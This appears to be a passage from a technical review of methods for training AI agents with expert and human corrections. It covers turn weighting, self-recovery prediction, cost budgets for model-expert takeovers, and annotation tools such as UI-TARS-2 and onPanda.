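The method also raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation. But in that experiment the expert looked only at the final action of one failed run per task, and there were no recovery turns. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether an expert can find the decisive turn in the middle of a long software repair.

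A way to locate errors that takes less work is to look for the turn where student and expert disagree most, which is how Zhao and Yu placed their takeovers. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Dense Is Not Enough*. They restored 286 states and let the same student continue from each for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the expert and once without. The hint brought no gain in 37% of cases, and the turn with the largest disagreement was the most useful one in only a third of the runs. They measured gain by the probability the expert gave to what the student wrote next, not by task success, so the figures are approximate. Disagreement can still help shortlist turns for a closer look. SCoRe's success filter does not compare the same student with and without help, as this test did.

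### SAGE-OPD: choosing how strongly to supervise each turn

SAGE-OPD does not try to find a single decisive turn. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, start from on-policy distillation and change how much each turn counts. The weight of a turn is

weight = i · c

where i says whether the turn needs correction and c says how sure the expert is. If an action is malformed or the environment rejects it, i is 1 automatically. For every other turn, the expert reads the history, the student's response and the environment's reply, and chooses one of three labels: "skip" (i = 0), "weak" (i = 0.5) or "strong" (i = 1). The confidence c is the probability of the expert's favorite next token, averaged over the turn. A turn labeled "weak" with a confidence of 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 0.4. The weights are finally rescaled to keep the total amount of training about the same.

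The table shows success rates on ALFWorld tasks set in unfamiliar rooms.

| Student | Expert | Ordinary distillation | SAGE-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8B | 56.7% | 61.9% |
| 1.7B | 8B | 61.9% | 70.2% |
| 0.6B | 32B | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| 1.7B | 32B | 74.9% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, is 11 of 134 tasks. Some of it may come from the extra expert queries, since ordinary distillation with twice as many runs reached 64.9% in the same setting. In the setting where SAGE-OPD fell behind, using the labels without the confidence weighting gave 79.1%, so the weighting does not always help.

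Results from Zhou and colleagues give some support for leaving acceptable turns alone. When they gave "weak" turns full weight, success in the second setting dropped from 70.2% to 61.9%, the same rate as ordinary distillation. The evidence from other benchmarks is less clear. On questions that require search, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter student improved only from 30.1% to 30.8%.

The method needs no verifier and no finished run, but the expert sees only the immediate reply to an action, not what follows. In the database example, it would have to judge the deletion from the message "212 rows deleted". The automatic rule also gives full weight to rejected actions, which are often the least harmful errors. When one student tried to put a book on a sofa, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The student lost one turn, and the reply showed immediately that the action had failed.

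The published labels are also debatable. The expert skipped a turn in which the student checked a cabinet for a knife and found nothing, which seems right, because an empty cabinet is a normal part of searching. But it chose "strong" when another student wrote that it had to find a plate, cool it and put it in a cabinet, and then went to a cabinet. Zhou and colleagues call that move inconsistent with the cooling step. The student had just said it still needed to find the plate, though, and a cabinet is a sensible place to look.

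### How often agents repair their own errors

None of these three methods predicts whether the student would have fixed the error without help. *When to Intervene?*, from October 2026, addresses that question with ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. Three of the recorded agents worked on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop and browser applications, and one worked on websites. Two language models marked where each error began, when the agent noticed it and when it was resolved. Three researchers then checked every annotation, although they could see the models' labels.

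| Agent and tasks | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 271 | 60.9% |
| All OSWorld agents | 1,202 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5, websites | 201 | 32.8% |

Repairs were usually quick, with a median delay of two turns on OSWorld and three on websites. A few took far longer, up to 78 turns on OSWorld and 48 on websites. In one typical case, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next turn and was back on the airline's page three turns later. In 172 of the 725 repaired cases, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error, but its later actions resolved it.

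The gap between OSWorld and the websites is hard to interpret because the agents were different and the website records had no screenshots to confirm a repair. All four models are well behind the best current agents. On tasks where all three OSWorld agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate was about 20 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so newer models may well repair more.

An agent can repair an error and still fail the task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% when the agent repaired all of its errors, 18.0% when it repaired some and 20.6% when it repaired none. One unrepaired error can evidently be enough to make a run fail. But a run with only some errors repaired must contain at least two, so that group probably includes harder tasks, and these figures don't measure how much one more repair would have helped. About a fifth of the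 runs with no repairs still succeeded, so some errors don't prevent completion and need no correction.

### Predicting self-recovery

The same study introduces ReCoF, which predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will repair it. Its input is the task and up to five steps ending with the error, including any screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors, estimate the probability that the agent will recover. A language model uses the same input to predict yes or no. A final model combines these predictions, and the weight it gives the classifiers depends on the language model's answer.

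The study scores the predictions with macro-F1. For each of the two outcomes, repaired and not repaired, F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of that outcome that are right) with recall (the share of such cases that the predictor finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

ReCoF's macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, was 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. Asking the language model for its verdict gave 68.8%, 72.9% and 61.7%. The test set has only 238 errors, so ReCoF's small lead for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance.

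The agent would have repaired about three in ten of the errors that ReCoF marks as needing help. ReCoF also misses between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agent never repairs, depending on the agent. In the test, the predictor is given the location of the error, which a real monitoring system would have to find first. The study did not run any interventions, so it is unknown whether acting on these predictions would lead to more completed tasks.

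### Does one repair help with the next?

In ReInBench, once an agent had repaired an error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. This gap does not show that the agent learned from the first repair.

Suppose half of all error types are easy, with a 90% chance of repair, half are hard, with a 20% chance, and the agent learns nothing during a run. An error the agent has repaired belongs to an easy type with probability 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. The chance that it repairs the next error of that type is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77%. For an error of an unrelated type, the chance is 55%, the average across all types. The gap arises only because a repaired error is probably an easy one.

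The study's method of counting errors adds to the problem, because a mistake that returns after the agent has fixed it counts as a new error. An agent that keeps clicking the wrong field and correcting itself produces a long series of same-type repairs, even though an agent that had learned would have stopped clicking there. The study also pairs each repaired error with every later one, so a single run with ten repaired errors contributes 45 pairs. All 613 pairs follow an earlier repair, so there is no comparison group without one.

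A proper test would replace the earlier mistake and its repair with neutral text of the same length, then restart the agent at the later error. If the agent then repaired the later error less often, the earlier repair had helped.

### When to wait

Whether to correct an error immediately depends on the chance of self-recovery and on what happens in the meantime. Let C be the cost of a correction and w the cost of letting the agent continue for a few more turns. Let q be the probability that it repairs the error within those turns. If it does not, the expert has to step in after all, and the delay has caused additional damage D. Assuming that a correction always works, the expected costs are

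correcting now: C

waiting: w + (1 − q)(C + D)

Waiting is cheaper when

q > (w + D) / (C + D)

In the billing manual detour, if the penalty is 10 for a correction, 1 for extra turns and 2 for further damage, waiting is better when the agent's chance of recovering in time, q, is above 3/12, or 25%. The OSWorld agents repaired 54.8% of their errors, but only about half of those repairs came within two turns. For a two-turn wait, q is therefore nearer 27% than 55%, which makes the decision close. A correction from a person usually carries a higher penalty than one from a model, which favors waiting.

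After searching for "test", the agent is about to delete 212 accounts. If losing real customers counts as 1,000, the threshold is 1,001/1,010, or 99.1%. An agent that checks its list nine times out of ten is not reliable enough to leave alone, and it would still fall short if a correction counted as 100 instead of 10, which would lower the threshold to 91%. Predicting self-recovery is therefore of little use for irreversible actions, and it's safer to require approval before every such call. ReInBench does not record which errors were reversible, so ReCoF can help estimate q but not D.

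When the student trains in a copy of the environment, the developer can restore the database afterward, so D is close to zero and the threshold falls to 10% if the other values stay the same. It usually makes sense to let the student finish and then look for the decisive error in the complete run, as SCoRe and PivotOPD do. For the deletion, the correction belongs before the call, on turn 4 or 5, because there is no recovery to teach afterward.

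A developer with such a copy can also measure q directly by restarting the student several times just after the error and counting how often it recovers without help. The number of restarts needs to be large enough to support the decision. If the student recovers in none of eight restarts, its true recovery rate could still be as high as 31%, which is above the 25% threshold for the detour.

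## Setting the budget for a model expert

A correction from a stronger model usually costs far less than one from a person, but a training set can need thousands of corrections, and the expert has to read a long history before each one. A developer can spend a fixed budget on additional complete expert runs, on longer takeovers, or on short takeovers from more states. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares these options on three benchmarks. The results support the title's claim well on two and less well on the third.

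### Two budgets and three prices

The researchers track the price of everything the expert does, including takeovers that a filter later discards. They also track the amount of expert text kept for training, which largely determines the GPU time for each pass through the data. Discarding a finished takeover reduces the amount of training text but not the price of the expert. A group that owns its GPUs and pays for its expert by the token will care mostly about that price.

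Commercial providers typically charge different prices for new input, cached input (text that the model already processed in a recent call) and output. One expert turn costs

cost = p_new · N_new + p_cached · N_cached + p_out · N_out

where each N is a number of tokens and each p is a price per token. Suppose that new input costs 1 per token, cached input 0.1 and output 5. The student has written a history of 20,000 tokens when the expert takes over, and each expert turn produces 500 tokens of output and 500 tokens of tool results.

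| Expert turn | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 500 | 22,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 500 | 5,600 |

The 1,000 new tokens on the later turns are the expert's previous response and the tool result. Three consecutive turns cost 33,600, or 11,200 each, which is half the cost of one turn on its own. The first reading of the student's history accounts for most of the total. With a history of 2,000 tokens, the cost per turn would fall much less, from 4,500 to 4,000.

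Long takeovers are still expensive at these prices. A 20-turn takeover costs 144,100, enough for four three-turn takeovers, each from a different state.

### The experiments

In all three environments, the researchers first trained an initial student by behavior cloning and let it attempt the training tasks. The expert took over at a random turn in each run, for at most K turns. The researchers then started again from the original model and trained it on both the expert's demonstrations and these takeovers. The basic version keeps every takeover, whether or not it leads to success.

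| | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | TB-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions that require searching Wikipedia | Household tasks in text | Command-line tasks |
| Turn limit for collection | 5 | 50 | 32 |
| Student | 3B | 0.5B | 8B |
| Expert | Qwen3, 235B | Qwen3, 8B, trained on these tasks | GLM-4.6 |
| First demonstrations | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,520 |
| Takeovers | 3,000 | 2,048 | 760 |
| Test tasks | 7,405 | 134 | 70 |

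TB-Dev is short for OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a small benchmark meant to track the larger Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The random turn is drawn so that every run counts equally. Lauffer and colleagues instead drew from a fixed range and discarded runs that had already ended, which favors long runs. If half of the tasks took the student 2 turns and the other half took 100, drawing from turns 1 to 100 this way would put about 98% of the takeovers in the long runs.

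Giving every run equal weight normally means waiting for the run to end and then restoring an earlier state. The researchers describe a way to avoid much of this work. Before the run starts, draw a turn between 1 and the limit T₀. If the student gets that far, the expert takes over at once. If the run ends earlier, after T turns, draw again between 1 and T and restore that state. The chance of choosing any particular turn is then

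1/T₀ + (T₀ − T)/T₀ · 1/T = 1/T

which is the same as drawing from the finished run.

The next table shows the shortest takeovers that clearly improved on the initial student and at least matched the best result from behavior cloning. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Costs include the first demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Takeover length | Gain over initial student | Gain over best behavior cloning | Expert cost compared with best behavior cloning |
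|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 turns | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% lower |
| TB-Dev | 3 turns | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% lower |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% lower |

The 82.7% saving partly reflects how little extra demonstrations helped on TB-Dev. The student scored 11.4% with 1,520 demonstrations, 11.1% with five times as many and 13.2% with all 15,209. The best score from demonstrations alone, 13.6%, took 7.5 times as many as the initial student had, so a method could save most of that money by not buying the extra ones. The initial student is a more informative baseline for judging the takeovers. If all demonstrations cost about the same, 760 three-turn takeovers added roughly 30% to the expert bill and raised the score by 7.65 points.

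On HotpotQA the gains are small but fairly certain, because the test has thousands of questions. On ALFWorld only full takeovers clearly improved on the initial student, but they cost almost as much as the best behavior cloning and scored similarly.

The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the test tasks, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. They also used test scores to choose the takeover length, which favors takeovers, and to pick the best behavior-cloning result, which favors behavior cloning.

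### How long the expert should stay

| Benchmark | Takeover length | Score compared with full takeovers | Cost compared with full takeovers | Score compared with one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 turns | −0.07 (−0.37 to 0.24) | 14.3% lower | +0.41 (0.07 to 0.75) |
| HotpotQA | 3 turns | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.33) | 4.2% lower | +0.51 (0.16 to 0.86) |
| TB-Dev | 3 turns | −0.59 (−6.16 to 4.97) | 21.6% lower | +7.76 (0.55 to 15.00) |
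| ALFWorld | 3 turns | −3.82 (−7.00 to −0.75) | About 30% lower | +0.75 (−2.15 to 3.73) |
| ALFWorld | 5 turns | −1.77 (−4.57 to 0.93) | 22.0% lower | +2.80 (−0.47 to 6.16) |

One turn was too few on HotpotQA and TB-Dev. On TB-Dev, the student trained on one-turn takeovers scored 11.3%, no better than the initial student. In a published example that suggests why, the task was to save a list of file names without the leading "./", and the student ran a command that kept it. The expert corrected the command in its first turn, checked the saved file in its second, and confirmed in its third that the task was complete. A one-turn takeover would have taught the student to fix the command but not to check the result and finish.

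Longer takeovers are more expensive, and a smaller share of their labels show the expert responding to a history that the student wrote alone. That share is one in three with three-turn takeovers and one in 20 with 20-turn takeovers. The rest of the money pays for examples of the expert continuing its own work, which complete demonstrations already provide.

The late turns may also be poor examples. In one version of the experiment, the expert took over only failed runs, and the researchers kept only its successes. On HotpotQA, dropping everything after the expert's third turn removed 1.6% of the training text and raised the score by 0.34 points (0.02 to 0.66). The researchers suspect that in the longest takeovers, the expert struggled before it succeeded. Claude's detours in the yamllint repair make this plausible, but the evidence is weak. The HotpotQA gain was the only clear improvement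 among 12 such comparisons, and its interval barely excludes zero. When the expert had taken over both successful and failed runs, cutting its ALFWorld takeovers after five turns lowered the score by 1.96 points (−4.48 to 0.56).

The case for short takeovers is weakest on ALFWorld. Five-turn takeovers scored 1.77 points lower than full takeovers, with an interval that includes zero but also a loss of more than four points. The published differences imply that they also scored about 0.65 points below the best behavior cloning, for about a quarter less money. A developer who pays for input would probably save less than that, because the researchers ran the ALFWorld expert on their own hardware and counted only its output tokens, leaving out the cost of reading the student's history.

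Stopping a takeover early mainly saves money. In two smaller tests on TB-Dev, full takeovers scored higher than three-turn ones, by 18.0% to 16.1% and by 16.7% to 14.7%. With 70 tasks, neither difference means much by itself, but together with the main result they give no sign that stopping early improves the student.

In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test of one-turn and full takeovers on a 2.5-billion-parameter model. They used the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and started every method from the same 12,180 candidate runs.

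| Training | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 19.00% |
| One expert turn at each student state | 24.88% |
| Full takeover | 30.75% |
| Full takeover, successes only | 16.50% |

Full takeovers beat single turns by almost six points. Training on them also took less compute, because the single-turn method repeats the history for each of its 59,377 labels. Its training data had 301 million input tokens, while the data for full takeovers had 53 million. The results confirm that one turn is too few, but they don't show that the expert has to finish the task, because the test included no takeovers of two to five turns.

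### Filtering before or after the takeover

A developer with a verifier can use it to check the expert's result and discard failed takeovers, as Lauffer and colleagues did. Or the developer can use it to check the student's result first and call the expert only for runs that failed. The table compares both options with keeping every full takeover. In the table, the second option also discards the expert's failed takeovers.

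| Benchmark and filter | Change in score | Expert cost | Expert text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, successful takeovers | −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.07) | Unchanged | 32.5% less |
| HotpotQA, failed runs only | −0.48 (−0.83 to −0.13) | 30.4% lower | 56.7% less |
| ALFWorld, successful takeovers | +1.21 (−1.59 to 4.01) | Unchanged | 10.8% less |
| ALFWorld, failed runs only | −1.40 (−4.29 to 1.40) | 41.5% lower | 46.1% less |

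Discarding failed takeovers mainly made training cheaper, but the developer still pays for them. If a share r of takeovers pass, each one kept costs 1/r times the price of a single takeover. Lauffer and colleagues saw a 12% pass rate on their harder tasks, and at that rate 1/r is more than eight.

Filtering can also hurt performance. In the BFCL test, only 37.2% of the takeovers passed, and the student trained on them scored 16.50%, barely above its starting point. Zhao, Chang and colleagues think the filter removed the hardest recoveries. But it also left about a quarter as much expert text, which could also explain the low score. They did not train on an equally small random sample, which would have separated the two explanations.

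Querying the expert only on failed runs saves money because the check for failure comes before the expert does any work. On ALFWorld, this cost about the same as using one-turn takeovers from all runs, but performance fell less. Compared with full takeovers from all runs, the score dropped by 1.4 points with querying only on failed runs and by 4.6 points with one-turn takeovers. Also cutting the takeovers from failed runs to five turns eliminated the 1.4-point loss.

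*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* never combines short expert takeovers with limiting the expert to failed runs. When the researchers limited the expert to failed runs, they still let it work to the end, because their success filter needed an outcome. Using short takeovers from failed runs and keeping them all, without that filter, would cost less than either method alone and seems the obvious next experiment. The student would still have to finish its attempt before the verifier could judge it, but student turns are cheap.

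### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and distillation

The same money could instead go to reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, the researchers asked how much reinforcement learning it would take to match a student trained on one-turn takeovers. Both methods started from the same student, which scored about 46% on 3,000 development questions. The takeover method raised this to 50.4% in 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, including 4.5 minutes for the student's runs and 15 for training. The expert cost $0.67, which the researchers converted into another two minutes at a rental price of $20 an hour.

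Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, took 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass 50.4%, which is 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing. Each algorithm ran once, and the comparison covers only the computing needed to reach that score, so it doesn't show which method would score higher with a larger budget. Reinforcement learning also needs no expert, although the expert accounted for less than a tenth of the computing here.

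To compare expert takeovers with on-policy distillation, the researchers used 128 ALFWorld tasks and a student with 0.6 billion parameters. The expert could take over for up to three turns. Collecting the takeover data and training on it took 0.67 GPU-hours, and the student solved 77.2% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. One pass of distillation took 0.70 GPU-hours and reached 72.2%. Twelve passes took 9.9 GPU-hours, and the best of them reached 72.9%. The takeover method's lead was wider in familiar rooms.

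The full distillation run used about 15 times as much GPU time as the takeovers, but only 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations. The two ratios differ because distillation needs fresh runs from the current student before every update, and the GPUs that hold the expert and the trainer sit mostly idle while those runs finish. Takeovers can instead be collected in one large batch. A better-organized distillation system could therefore close much of the gap in GPU time without changing the method.

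Stronger forms of distillation than the one in this comparison also exist. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached 83.0% on ALFWorld with ordinary distillation and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They found that late turns gave a weak and noisy training signal. Student and expert often disagreed less there on failed runs than on successful ones, probably because loops make the next words easy for both models to predict. Stopping runs earlier and giving the remaining late turns more weight raised the score to 86.3% and cut training from 4.42 hours to 1.93. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 72.9% because the student was larger, but the improvement shows how much the results of distillation depend on how developers run it.

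Improving distillation can also require takeovers. To repair the expert they used for scoring, Zhao and Yu ran eight takeovers from each of up to 2,400 states, for a total of up to 19,200. A fair comparison would include these takeovers in the budget.

### What the budget experiments leave open

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* covers one round of collection with students of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It gives no rule for choosing the takeover length without trying several, and its dollar figures rest on estimates of how much input the provider had cached. The experiments also varied the length of takeovers while keeping their number fixed. Short takeovers therefore cost less, but the experiments did not test the main argument for them, which is that the savings can pay for takeovers from more starting states.

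The need for an expert also changes during training, which a single round of data collection can't show. *DTDD* (2026) lets the expert take over during training whenever its predictions differ enough from the student's. On ALFWorld, the expert took over 90.2% of the time at first and almost never once the student had improved. Takeovers resumed briefly around update 180, when the student became unstable. At its best checkpoint, the student averaged 81.32% success, against 76.49% for ordinary distillation. The method requires the expert's token probabilities, but a developer without them can still reduce expert use similarly by collecting data in rounds and requesting fewer takeovers in each.

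Corrections may not be the largest item in the budget. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trained web agents, the expert read 26.3 million input tokens. The first demonstrations accounted for 21.8 million of these (83%) and the correction stage for 17%. In a similar project, a developer would save more by collecting fewer demonstrations than by cutting back on takeovers.

### A pilot sweep

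A small trial can find a suitable takeover length before the developer commits the full budget:

1. Train an initial student on complete expert runs. Let it attempt a few hundred training tasks, save the state at every turn, and pick one turn at random from each run.
2. Have the expert finish every task from there, and record its new input, cached input and output on each turn. A three-turn takeover is just the beginning of a full one, so this single collection supplies the data and the price for every length.
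3. Train one student on the first turn of each takeover, others on the first three and the first five, and another on the full takeovers. Train one more on additional complete expert runs that cost as much as the three-turn takeovers.
4. Choose the checkpoint for each student by letting it attempt held-out tasks. The loss on held-out expert runs is a poor guide. In 10 of 11 behavior-cloning runs on HotpotQA, that loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the best students came from the third pass or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have cost 2.1 to 6.7 points.
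5. Compare the students on the same new test tasks, and choose the cheapest length whose interval rules out a loss that would matter. This can take more tasks than benchmarks provide. Detecting the 1.77-point difference on ALFWorld would have taken more than 320 games, and the test had 134.
6. Spend the money saved by the chosen length on takeovers from more states, and check that the score rises.
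7. If there is a verifier for the training tasks, repeat the chosen length on failed runs only and keep every takeover. If the score holds up at equal cost, use that version for the full collection, and repeat the sweep when the student has clearly improved.

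## Having people correct a running agent

A person who corrects an agent has to see the information it receives, judge its next step and enter a better one, often many times in a single run. Some tools let the person stop a bad action before it happens, while others show it only after the run has ended. This timing affects which situations the student model later learns to handle.

### Live correction in UI-TARS-2

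ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 operates computers, phones and browsers by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how people correct it during a task:

1. The annotator receives a task and a virtual machine in the cloud, whose screen arrives as live video.
2. The latest version of the model proposes possible next actions, together with its reasoning.
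3. The annotator accepts a proposal or enters a better thought and action. The tool shows screen coordinates, which helps with placing clicks, and completes partly typed commands.
4. The machine carries out the chosen action, the screen changes, and the model makes new proposals.
5. The platform stores the complete run. Runs that pass a quality check join the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the rest go into an earlier, less selective training stage.

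ByteDance periodically replaces both the model that makes the proposals and the set of tasks, so that annotators spend their time on mistakes the current agent still makes.

The developers call this supervision "strictly on-policy", but that holds at most until the annotator first replaces an action. The agent might not have reached the later states alone, as in turn mixing. If the agent proposes a bad action on 5% of turns and the annotator replaces every one, about half of the runs contain a human action after 14 turns, and 92% do after 50.

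A careful annotator also prevents mistakes, so the student learns to avoid errors but gets little practice in recovering from them, for example by leaving a wrong page or reopening a closed window. Annotators could let some harmless errors through and correct the following turn. The ALFWorld replays by He and colleagues suggest that this would lose little, since correct actions on the two turns after a pivotal mistake rescued about as many runs as preventing the mistake did.

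ByteDance's experiments do not isolate the benefit of interactive annotation. The closest comparison is between the model before and after its last round of reinforcement learning. The table also includes the previous version, UI-TARS-1.5, and gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2 before the last reinforcement learning | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 42.5 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
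| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.2 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.2 |

On the desktop and phone benchmarks, nearly all of the improvement over UI-TARS-1.5 appeared in the last stage, which involved no human corrections. On websites, most of the improvement came earlier. But the middle column also reflects a new base model, other human and synthetic data, and successful runs the agent produced by itself, so the corrections may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

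### Repairing finished runs

For the first version of the agent, ByteDance had annotators correct finished runs. *UI-TARS* (2025) reports that they looked for a wrong step and wrote two labels for it. The first gave the thought and action the agent should have produced at that step. The second gave the best next step after the mistake. For example, if the agent had closed a page it meant to bookmark, the second label was to reopen the page and try the bookmark button again. ByteDance masked the mistake during training.

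ByteDance later criticized this procedure because it reveals a weakness only after the task has failed, when the annotator can no longer intervene. The correction also goes untested. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent whose corrections come from a model, explains that the developers cannot restore a real phone to its state before the error, so they get a single corrected step with no evidence of what it would have led to.

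Finished runs still have advantages. The annotator knows how the task ended, which helps with errors that look successful at the time, such as the database deletion. The annotator can also label what actually happened after each mistake. Nobody has to be watching when the agent fails, so developers can use failures that occur during ordinary work.

In two more recent phone-agent projects, people correct runs after they finish. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), annotators replay failures from production logs and internal tests after Xiaomi has removed names, phone numbers and similar details. They correct only the first key error, on the grounds that most later errors follow from it. Xiaomi keeps the wrong step in the history for recovery training, in which a stronger model takes over for a limited number of steps. In *SecAgent* (2026), people check and correct the agent's runs,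 and the developers discard everything after the first error. They then retrain the agent on all the data collected so far, as in DAgger.

Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of the 100 tasks in the company's own test on real phones. This score does not isolate the effect of the human corrections, because training also used about 1.2 million steps from other and mixed sources, two kinds of reinforcement learning and the model takeovers, and Xiaomi did not train a version without the corrections for comparison.

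Sometimes a run fails because the task was too demanding, even though no step was wrong. In these cases, BlueLM-GUI keeps the correct opening steps and rewrites the task to match what the agent achieved. An annotation tool needs a similar option, or annotators will feel obliged to find an error where there is none.

### Replacing one token

Rewriting a whole thought and action takes time, and the result may read unlike anything the agent would write. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets annotators change as little as possible. The annotator reads the model's response from the start, with each token shaded by the probability the model gave it, and stops at the first wrong one. Hovering over that token shows the model's 20 most likely tokens for that position. The annotator clicks one, or types a replacement if none fits. The tool then discards the rest of the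 response, and the model continues from the corrected text.

In the published example, a model describing an image wrote "triangles" where it should have written "shapes". The annotator chose "shapes" from the list, and the model continued until it began the word "parallelogram" for a trapezoid. This time the annotator typed the right word, and the rest of the answer was acceptable.

An agent's reasoning and tool calls appear as one stream of tokens, and the annotator can correct either. A tool call can wait for approval before it runs, which matters because discarding the text afterward does not undo an action in the environment. The annotator can fix the call's arguments and let it proceed, or reject it with a note.

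Yang and colleagues compared this method with two common alternatives: post-editing, where the annotator revises the model's answer by hand, and ranking, where the annotator orders four answers from best to worst. The study had three annotators and 21 image-description prompts. Each annotator used every method on seven prompts and never saw the same prompt twice. The last row gives the change in perplexity, measured by the model that wrote the first drafts, relative to fresh answers from that model.

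| | onPanda | Post-editing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 681 s | 336 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 711 s | 684 s |
| Workload, out of 10 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Prompts with an acceptable answer | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| Change in perplexity | +0.9% | +36.3% | −0.8% |

The median time fell by 52% compared with post-editing, but the mean, which determines the total labor cost, fell by only 27%. People who compared the final answers preferred onPanda's to the post-edited ones in 54.8% of pairs, so the time saving does not seem to have lowered quality. The perplexity figures support the claim that onPanda's answers stay close to the model's own style. The exact savings are uncertain because the study used so few people and prompts, and the tools differed in their interfaces as well as their methods.

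These times may not transfer to agent runs. Part of the time saved came from errors that recur in a description. A post-editor has to fix every mention of the triangles, while onPanda's user fixes the first and the model keeps the rest consistent. Much of the work in an agent run is reading new screens, waiting for tools and checking whether the last action had the intended effect, and faster editing shortens none of that. The method also assumes that errors are rare, because if the model goes wrong every few words, the annotator ends up writing the response.

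StepFun, the company behind the tool, has used it in production for 1,257 agent sessions. The median session lasted 31 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for image tasks. A typical agent session included about five tool calls and nine corrections. Annotators typed 37% of those corrections instead of choosing them from the list, compared with 25% for images. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to models that were not yet good at the tasks. They did not run a controlled study with agents or test whether training on the corrections improves a model.

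Annotators also disagree about where a response first goes wrong. When four people independently corrected the same 21 answers, pairs of them chose the same position 31% of the time and came within four tokens 44% of the time. Random choice would give about 0.2% and 1.8%, so they agree far more often than chance, but the stored position is still one reasonable choice among several.

*On Policy Annotation* (2025), by the Terminal-Agent team, describes a simpler version of the idea for the command line. The model proposes a command, and the annotator presses one key to run it or another to edit it. If the model proposes searching a log for "Error", the annotator can change only that word to "Timeout". This suits people who know what to do next but don't remember the syntax. The team reports no training results.

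### When people step in

An annotation tool like ByteDance's requires a decision on every turn, but ordinary users intervene only when they want to. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web runs in which 20 people worked with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Each person did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own.

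People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a run on the set tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. The published total of 1,476 human steps is about three times what these averages imply, so the total and the averages must be based on different ways of counting steps. Some people stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself. Others did so because the agent was not following their preferences, or to take over a part it handled badly, such as a drop-down menu or a captcha.

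Guo and colleagues sorted the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the run they acted and whether they handed control back.

| Style | Interventions | Timing | Control afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Very rare | | |
| Hands-on | Frequent | Fairly late | Often returned to the agent |
| Collaborative | Selective | Earlier | Consistently returned |
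| Takeover | Infrequent | Late | Usually kept by the person |

The researchers set the number of groups at four before clustering, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the natural divisions. The differences between users still matter for training. If a developer counts every step a user let pass as approved, a hands-off user will seem to approve nearly everything, including the errors. Someone who steps in late may be correcting a mistake made many turns earlier, so the first human action does not reliably mark the first error. In ByteDance's tool, by contrast, annotators accept deliberately, though a tired annotator may still accept too readily.

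The researchers also trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The best model, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But predicting that nobody will ever intervene also gives 85.3%, because people intervened on only 37 of the 251 test steps. The F1 score for interventions, which is more informative, was 0.302 for the trained model, 0.286 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training, and 0.257 for predicting an intervention on every step. The published scores imply that the trained model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and predicted another 8 that didn't happen.

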